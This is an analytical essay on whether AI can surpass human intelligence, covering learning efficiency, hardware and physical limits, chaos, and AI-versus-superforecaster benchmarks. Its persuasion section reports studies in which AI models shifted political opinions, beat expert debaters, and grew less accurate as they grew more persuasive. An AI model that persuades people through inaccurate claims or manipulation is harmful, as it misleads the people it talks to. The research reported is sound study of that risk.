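A person can believe that humans are universal learners and still expect machines to outperform everyone alive. Hall writes that if humans are universal learners, machines will differ from them "quantitatively and not qualitatively", but that difference could be large. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run it a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It would read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to call such a mind strictly more powerful than a human one.

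Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. This was one reason he thought self-improvement would start slowly. Instead, as Smith remarks, AI threatened the work of mathematicians before that of truck drivers.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet's argument concerns how well a mind learns. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Leaving out the adjustments for difficulty, the idea is:

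intelligence ≈ new skill gained / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two players with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A chess program that became strong through enormous amounts of practice may score low, however well it plays.

In a series of posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes at length in Noahpinion, Chollet described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. Many people instead imagine it as a number like height, which could go up forever, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further work achieves little. He allows that clever individuals are not quite at the bound yet. Even close to the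 bound, small gains could matter a great deal on a long job, as with the chess programs in Hutter's example.

A simple case shows why learning efficiency must have an upper bound. Suppose a learner has to identify a hidden rule from 1,024 equally likely candidates, and each example eliminates half of those that remain. Ten examples are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and no learner can reliably do it with nine. Someone who needs twelve is already at 83% of the maximum efficiency and could save at most two examples. For learning in general, the corresponding ideal is AIXI's method of prediction.

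The bound is therefore real, but whether people are close to it has to be measured. To show that they are, an experimenter would have to give people many unfamiliar tasks, work out how few examples an ideal learner with the same starting knowledge would need, and find that people need hardly more. If a machine with the same starting knowledge learned the same tasks from a tenth of the examples, Chollet's claim about people would be wrong. The posts that Smith quotes report no such comparison.

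Starting knowledge would be hard to measure. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are born with extremely little knowledge of the world and a great ability to learn. But if evolution supplied a lot of useful knowledge, such as knowledge about objects, faces and language, the denominator is larger and human efficiency is lower than it looks.

The nearest thing to a test is ARC, a series of puzzles that Chollet designed for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule and asks the solver to apply it to a new case. People scored about 85% while AI systems scored much lower, and Towell accepts this as real evidence for Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical reply to the posts. That gap no longer exists at the frontier. With suitable software, GPT-6 Astra got almost everything right on the newer ARC-AGI-3. This doesn't prove that the model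 learns more efficiently than people, since it trained on far more text than anyone could read. But the earlier gap showed only that people were ahead of the machines of the time, not that they were near the optimum.

### What notebooks and computers can supply

Chollet agrees that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. His 2017 essay, summarized in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, similarly argued that the environment holds people back more than their brains do.

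Towell calls this the weakest part of the argument. A person can record 500 quantities in a notebook but can keep only about seven in mind at once, and so may never see a pattern that involves all 500 together. Even checking every group of seven would take some 47 million years at one group per second, because there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ such groups.

His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another all at once. AlphaFold solved the problem after biologists with supercomputers had tried for decades without success. Towell grants that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but thinks evolution made the ball round only in the directions that mattered to our ancestors.

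Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use. But if AI systems count as tools, people with tools can match AI by definition, and his claim has no bearing on whether intelligence has a ceiling. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with experts who have the technology of 2010. Smith takes Chollet to mean that groups of people with pre-AI computing tools could come close to AI's competence in science, but protein folding is evidence against that version of the claim.

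Tools also speed up only the part of the work that people hand over to them. If a computer does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the usual pace, the whole job goes ten times faster, and a better computer that does the same 90% can't improve on that. A machine that also does the remaining 10% doesn't have this limit.

### Noah Smith's version

Smith had proposed a similar idea a year before Chollet's posts. He suggested that people may be highly specialised in a few mental tasks, namely finding patterns in scarce data, combining them into judgement, and putting them into words, and may be close to the theoretical maximum at those tasks. If so, AI would far surpass people in mathematics and coding, but would never be much better than the most thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant or recommending a film, because the data contain only so much information and some error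 in any prediction is unavoidable.

He supports this by observing that AI has become much better at mathematics, coding and forecasting, while chatbots don't seem much more intelligent to talk to. He adds that Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but would sound like any fairly smart person when talking about where to get lunch.

Neither observation is strong evidence. Tao has spent his life on mathematics, not restaurants, so we can learn little from his lunch advice about the best advice possible. Ordinary conversation is also a poor way to detect great intelligence, because the person judging it may not recognise an answer better than their own.

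Smith thinks AI would still matter if such a limit existed, and he disagrees with Chollet about what groups of people can do. He argues that each person in a group can notice only patterns that fit in one mind, and then has to compress them into words for the others. A single machine can work with a vast, diffuse pattern without breaking it up.

The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss does this, including the people who work there. Each employee has learned a different set of small tricks, often without noticing, so no one could write down the whole method or steal it. A machine that received recordings of all the work, along with data from sensors throughout the plant, might be able to work out the whole method.

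Smith suspects that much of the world obeys what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex for any person to grasp or communicate but can still be used. Human language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it and made little progress before language models learned to produce it. He speculates that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may be similar. A reader replied on Noahpinion that engineers already control many systems without knowing their laws, using simple devices that correct deviations. This approach works when someone knows the desired state and can measure departures from it, as with a thermostat, but it wouldn't reveal an unknown protein's shape.

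If Smith is right about groups, Hall's argument from science needs a qualification. There may be no limit to what science can eventually learn, but individual people have to understand what it learns and communicate it in words. A community of machines that could share knowledge directly would not have that restriction.

### Are people general at all?

Deutsch regards people as universal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by the language-model critic LeCun, argues that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. On this view, evolution fitted people to survive in the physical world, and they adapt very well to tasks of that sort. They seem general to themselves because they rarely attempt anything else.

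The authors' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. He is superb compared with other people but not compared with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. They argued that a brain is general in Turing's sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but reply that even if it were true, people's limited time, memory and attention would still let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

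The number of possible problems is enormous. Ten yes-or-no questions can be answered in 1,024 ways, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to assign a yes or no to each of those combinations. But almost all of these problems follow no pattern, which weakens both this argument and the authors' argument from the no-free-lunch theorem. The Carlsen example is better evidence, because people care about chess and have studied it for centuries.

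The authors also argue that specialised machines will beat general ones, so one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. AlphaFold fits this view, but recent results in mathematics fit it less well, since general-purpose language models now produce some of the most impressive ones. The authors don't expect progress to stop near human level. They propose that the field aim for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all.

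Smith agrees that people are specialists but concludes that they are close to perfect at their specialities. Chess isn't a direct counterexample, because evolution never selected people for playing it, but it does show how unreliable an impression of near-perfection can be. Until programs overtook grandmasters, spectators could compare grandmasters only with other people, so they couldn't see how much better the game could be played. Anyone who now thinks a wise friend's advice is about as good as advice can get is also comparing the friend only with other people.

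## Limits of brains and limits of machines

Comparing brains with computers might show how far intelligence could exceed human level, if at all. Comparing people with one another cannot show this. Biologists know a good deal about why the human brain isn't bigger or faster. Those constraints make a ceiling near human level plausible if they apply to every thinking machine, but give no reason to expect one if they apply only to living tissue.

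### What holds a brain back

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is a lot for an animal. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and for most of human history people had to get all of that energy by hunting and gathering. A larger brain was worth having only if it helped them get more food than it used up.

The head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth. A much wider pelvis would make walking on two legs less efficient, and difficult births are already common.

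Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Real brains are much more sparsely connected, but across mammals, when the grey matter (mostly cell bodies and local connections) is ten times larger, the white matter (the long-distance wiring) is about seventeen times larger. Signals also take longer to travel along longer wires, since nerve fibres carry them at only about 1 to 120 metres per second. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but Kaura writes in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which they would start to misfire at random.

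Evolution also had to balance one mental ability against another. In one experiment the drug modafinil, which increases alertness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs, and stimulants can make strong performers worse. Too much focus can be as harmful as too little, because people also need to know when to give up on one thing and try another. Suppose that someone who searches a place for t seconds finds a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of what is there, and needs 5 seconds to move to the next place. The average rate of finding things is

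(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is highest when t is about 3 seconds. Someone who stays for 15 seconds finds nearly everything in each place but does less than half as well overall.

Most of these constraints don't apply to computers. Childbirth doesn't limit the size of a data centre, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Heat and wiring do cause problems for chip designers, but at a far larger scale than a skull. But the problem of when to give up comes from the task itself, so it affects any mind with limited resources. A machine can reduce it by running several copies, some of which persist while others move on, but each copy uses computing power that could have gone to something else.

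### The hardware compared

In round numbers, brains and computers compare like this:

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres per second | 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second | A chip runs at about 2 billion cycles per second |
| Power | 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for one leading AI chip |
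| Working memory | About seven items | The text of several books |
| Copying | Impossible; training a new expert takes decades | About 40 seconds for a model with a trillion parameters, over a 400-gigabit link |

A signal that travels at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 3,000 kilometres. A machine spread across a continent could therefore send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does, though it might not be able to send as much information at once.

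Switching rates overstate computers' speed advantage over brains. A chip may switch ten million times as fast as a neuron, but the brain's some 86 billion neurons work in parallel, so the difference in switching rates doesn't imply that a machine can think ten million times as fast as a person.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the direct sharing of experience. All six grow as computing power increases. Direct sharing has the weakest human equivalent. If a thousand identical copies of a system each spend a day on different cases, they can pool what they learned, and each can benefit from a thousand days' experience. A thousand doctors would have to put their experience into words, and would lose much of it in doing so. Pooling has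 limits too, since a record of someone else's decisions may not teach a system what it would have learned by making them itself.

Genewein and colleagues also mention possible disadvantages of digital machines. Analogue hardware, such as the brain, could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and express so little at a time. A machine without that limit might not need such abstractions, and so might not develop them. Machines seem to acquire some of them from training on human writing, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

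### How far physics lets computers go

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, names only two things that no machine will ever do, however intelligent: break the laws of physics, or compute something that no Turing machine can. The laws of physics still allow machines a wide range of abilities.

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

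E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip of 2025 draws about 1,000 watts and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the chip uses about 170,000 times as much.

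Closing that gap would take a little over 17 doublings in efficiency. Under Koomey's law, which Walsh cites, computations per joule have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 28 years. Progress has been slower since about 2000, so it would probably take longer, if engineers can get there at all. In theory, computers that avoid erasing information could use even less energy.

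The same calculation is much less reliable for the brain, because estimates of its computing power range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In the middle of that range, the brain is about 25 times as efficient as the chip but uses about 7,000 times the minimum energy. Even at the top of the range it uses about 70 times the minimum, so evolution has not brought the brain to the physical limit.

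Limits on speed are even more remote. Bremermann's limit, which follows from the energy contained in matter, is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. If the AI chip and its packaging weigh a kilogram, the chip runs about 10³² times slower than this. No known engineering could come close to the limit, so it doesn't constrain machines in practice.

### The coincidence argument

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Cities, writing, science and computers followed quickly by the standards of evolution. If a noticeably less intelligent ancestor had been able to build a civilisation, it would probably have done so. People are therefore likely to be close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the highest level possible.

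In *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on his 2010 article, which defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion. One critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, doubted that AI could ever far surpass people, but agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were the highest level possible. Chalmers goes further and says it would be surprising if the minimum were even close to the maximum. There are a vast number of possible ways to compute, and he sees no reason why evolution should have nearly exhausted them.

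One weakness of the argument is that people with roughly modern brains lived without farming for most of our species' history of about 300,000 years. Climate, population or the slow accumulation of knowledge may explain why civilisation began when it did. However, 300,000 years is less than 0.1% of the time that brains have existed.

The fossil record also suggests that a biological limit may be close. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over about three million years, then stopped growing well before farming began. If limited food and the difficulty of childbirth stopped this growth, human intelligence may be near both the minimum needed for civilisation and the maximum possible for an ape that walks upright. But such a limit would not apply to machines.

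Placing the upper limit for all minds exactly at human level requires a special reason, and Deutsch's idea of universality would supply one. If the ability to explain things is all or nothing, no further step is possible beyond the one that made civilisation possible. The coincidence argument can't refute this, but Chalmers points out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be machines of the same computational class, even though they differ enormously in intelligence.

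Walsh also cautions that the limit might not be far above us, which is harder to answer. He suggests that intelligence, as a complex phenomenon, might have limits of its own that nobody can derive from physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. But Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that the limit is not fixed and that a larger brain could keep track of more relationships. Walsh himself thinks the physical limits of an electronic machine are probably much higher than the biological limits of a brain.

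He also describes how progress could run out without hitting any wall. If the first improvement adds half of the original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

A system could improve itself for ever without getting beyond twice its starting level, if its gains shrink fast enough. Chalmers rules this out by assuming that each generation of AI can design a successor better by at least some fixed amount. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and admits that his case may depend largely on it. In its favour, he argues that small differences in design ability often lead to much larger differences in the things designed. He adds that designers can leap to a distant, better design, whereas evolution has to move in small steps. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad replies that such growth assumptions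 are scientifically implausible.

That dispute is about how fast and how far self-improvement would go. A system that never got beyond twice human intelligence would fall short of an intelligence explosion, but it would still be well above the best human experts. The coincidence argument is strong evidence against a ceiling right at human level, but much weaker evidence about whether the ceiling is two or a million times higher.

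### Can one mind be good at everything?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is a mistake to place minds on a single scale (Kelly 2017). A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, yet nobody would call it more intelligent than a person. Engineers know that "you cannot optimize every dimension", and Kelly expects the same to be true of minds. He thinks future AIs would be more like a collection of alien species than a ladder, and that no single one would do everything better than people.

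Kelly also asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He reasons that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are finite, so reason must be finite too. The coincidence argument is one answer. A reader of an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel offers another, pointing out that speed is also limited, yet machines can still be extremely fast by human standards. The fastest sprinters run at about 12 metres per second, and the speed of light, the upper limit, is 25 million times higher.

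Hoel's essay *superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017) develops Kelly's point about trade-offs. Hoel asks readers to imagine a superorganism that outcompetes every living thing in its own habitat. It would have to survive heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such a creature, he argues, because adapting to one environment usually means doing worse in another. Hoel believes that intelligence works the same way. He bases this on a loose principle that he thinks applies throughout biology and engineering, rather than on the stricter no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all possible problems. As evidence, he cites research in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games.

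Later AI systems have weakened that evidence. In updates to the essay, Hoel acknowledges that single systems now do well at many different tasks, and he expects AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The analogy also leaves out how well a species can do without being perfectly adapted. People are not perfectly adapted to every habitat, but as Kaura observes, human civilisation has spread to almost every place on Earth that interests people and can defeat nearly any animal there. An AI could likewise lose to a specialist at some tasks and still be far better than people at most of the things they care about.

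Kaura's main reply is that the known trade-offs in human thinking mostly come from the limits of organic tissue. A brain uses much of its capacity to keep a body alive and get along with other people, so a machine has a lot it can give up before it must sacrifice anything useful. People who do well on one kind of mental test also usually do well on others, whereas they would tend to do badly on the others if mental abilities competed with one another. This is good evidence that people haven't reached a point where every gain requires a loss. It doesn't show that no such point exists, and Kaura accepts that machines may eventually reach one.

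A machine can avoid trade-offs in ways that a brain can't. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* allows that generalists might always be much worse than specialists, but notes that one could build a good generalist by connecting specialists. Such a system would only need to store many skills and choose the right one. A computer can switch programs in seconds, whereas an animal can't change its body to suit each task.

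### More speed or more intelligence?

None of this helps machines much if better hardware makes them faster but not more intelligent. Walsh illustrates this worry with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

In a different thought experiment, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Even if it thought no better than we do, he says, it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. His example works because it starts with minds that can already solve the problem. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so it would help a physicist a great deal but do very little to help a dog play chess.

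Kelly would object that thinking was only part of the project. Its staff also had to build reactors and separate uranium, and no amount of thought could have done that in a second. He calls the belief that intelligence alone drives progress "thinkism".

Chess shows how little raw speed can help. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead by brute force means examining 35 times as many positions. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further, counting each side's moves separately, because 35⁴ is about 1.5 million. A better search method helps more. A standard technique skips lines of play that cannot affect the decision, and at best it lets the same computer look twice as far ahead. Genewein and colleagues argue that, in AI generally, giving brute-force search more computing power fails on nearly all serious problems,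 and the breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly.

Modern AI systems, however, can use extra hardware to acquire better methods. Training a larger model on more data produces better predictions, not just faster ones. Genewein and colleagues note that performance has often improved predictably with computing power, following approximate power laws. The returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.05, a typical figure for early language models, ten times as much computing power reduces prediction error by only about 11%. But a model with slightly lower average error can succeed at a kind of task that earlier models failed.

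Extra hardware can also run more copies of a finished model. If 10,000 copies work on a problem for four days, they put in 960,000 hours, or about 110 years for one copy working without a break. The result also depends on how capable each copy is. A century of work by a model from 2020, which struggled with school arithmetic, would probably add little, much as a dog would not reach human insights by thinking faster.

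## Limits set by an unpredictable world

A machine cannot predict the next toss of a fair coin, no matter how fast it thinks or how many copies of it run. Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner could remove with the information available. If people have already removed nearly all the other error on some tasks, even a perfect reasoner would barely beat them, and those tasks would have a ceiling near human level whether or not intelligence itself has one.

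The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes this precise. It is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

average Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

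Better reasoning can shrink the first term but not the second. If the true chance is 70%, a decent forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect one who says 70% scores 0.21, which is less than 5% lower.

The second term depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster knows only that incumbents win half of a group of elections, the lowest possible average score is 0.25. If a poll shows that incumbents have an 80% chance of winning in half of those elections and a 20% chance in the other half, the lowest possible average falls to 0.16. A machine that reads every local newspaper might therefore beat a person who reasons equally well but has less time to read.

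Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think it can far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, as it has in chess, where speed matters a great deal. In many other areas, they think irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". Smith suspects the same of restaurant advice.

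In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions are hard to make exact, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

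### Chaos

The weather follows known physical laws, yet nobody can predict it a month ahead. It is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every two days. If e is the initial error and L is the error at which a forecast becomes useless, the forecast lasts

T = 2 × log₂(L/e) days

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by about twenty days, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by only about forty.

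In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited computing power would face low ceilings on some tasks. Weather simulations that run more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better measurement could not remove the limit, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Short-range weather forecasts have improved at a roughly linear rate, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this results from applying exponentially more computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

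In the simpler case of pinball, Heninger (2023) calculated that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces, since 5¹² is about 240 million. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely than that would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

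Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. Past records show how often it rains in London in a given month, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, but in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Unpredictability puts a ceiling near human level only if people are already close to the limit, and in hurricane forecasting they were not. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. DeepMind reports that the model predicts paths about a day further ahead than earlier models could with the same accuracy. If errors doubled every two days, gaining a day would be equivalent to cutting the initial error by about 30%. A storm's strength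 is harder to predict than its path.

The official forecasts come from experts with excellent simulations, so this is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, though for storms rather than politics. The experts' forecasts contained a good deal of avoidable error. But the gain is a day, not a month, as one would expect if each extra day requires cutting the error by a fixed percentage.

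### Forecasting world events

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but in July 2026 he called their forecasting prediction "a great test case". He wrote that if AI matches the best human forecasters and then levels off, there may be something special about human level. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

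The benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, no model can have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and from similar forecasting sites. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A program generates the other half from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute converts the Brier score B into an index:

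index = 100 × (1 − √B)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

AI quickly caught up with superforecasters. In April 2026, the best AI system's Brier score on market questions was still about 50% worse than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system, which looks up recent news and combines several models' forecasts, also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On database questions, 17 entries ranked above them. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

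Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in the comparison were two years out of date. They come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered each question once, working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams have done better than individuals in experiments. The company also thinks that too many questions depend on looking up data, and that AI systems may just be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

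The company also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system relied heavily on the market's forecasts and did about as well as the market, while superforecasters did better than both. In September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut when the market put its probability in the low 90s. But the newspaper tested the AI on past decisions, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that live tests have not reliably reproduced such results.

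*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the copying objection. An entrant who repeated the market price shown with each question would score about 70.9 on the index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to doing so. The superforecasters had seen the market prices too, so both had the same starting point and scored above it by about the same amount.

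About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If an event priced at 95% really has a 95% chance, even a perfect forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.0475 and can hardly improve on the price. A tie on questions like these is weak evidence about who would win on questions that leave more room for skill.

Metaculus runs tournaments with fresh human forecasts that the bots can't see. It compares the pooled answers of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were behind by 20 points per question. The gap had fallen to 1.25 points by the spring 2026 tournament, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put it at 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. These tournaments address the complaint about old human scores but not the one about teamwork, because Metaculus combines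 separate forecasts statistically.

People look stronger when results are compared individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Pooling helps bots only if they are good. All 274 summer bots together were 12 points behind the professionals. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places in spring, but a bot was leading the summer round on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

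Good Judgment thinks that superforecasters who use AI will outperform both superforecasters alone and AI alone. If they do, AI alone has not reached the limit set by irreducible error, since people can still improve on its forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, and the same could become true of forecasting.

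Markets offer another test. One company founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, doubling the money about every two weeks. He did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits. Another founder said that an AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Such profits show that prices contained avoidable error, but not that AI is better than the best people, who also beat prediction markets although they can't research hundreds of them a week.

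The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but narrowly, since AI has matched trained people without clearly passing them. It is unclear from the scores whether AI has reached a limit or will keep improving beyond human level. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes clear room for improvement in conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts think AI is still worse at these than top superforecasters.

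The Forecasting Research Institute is studying these questions with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can replay the same position many times and observe the range of outcomes, whereas a real election happens only once. With enough replays, they could estimate the true probability of an event in the game and directly measure how much the error in human and machine forecasts exceeds the irreducible error.

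### Persuasion

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But a persuader can succeed without predicting exactly what each person will do, as long as enough people shift toward what the persuader wants. Early comparisons of AI with human persuaders gave mixed results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes largely to differences in context.

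*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.8 points. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

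Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling GPT-4o's effect by size alone would take about 25 million times as much. Training methods mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than three points. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiments showed no point at which persuasion stopped improving, but they didn't compare AI with people.

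Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made that comparison in 18,978 conversations. Their human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

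| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in these groups had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

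The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it matters a great deal in written persuasion. The AI might lose part of its advantage in spoken conversation, since people talk several times faster than the debaters typed.

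AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, but this doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had already discussed an experiment in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, and pointed out that people often donate willingly. Persuading someone to give their savings to a swindler would be a better test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier experiments also did not track how often models use manipulative techniques.

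The prediction about self-interest therefore remains largely untested, but the argument for it is now weaker. If human persuaders were already near the limit, AI could not have beaten champions by four points after the champions had prepared, practised and studied its methods.

### Where the ceiling holds

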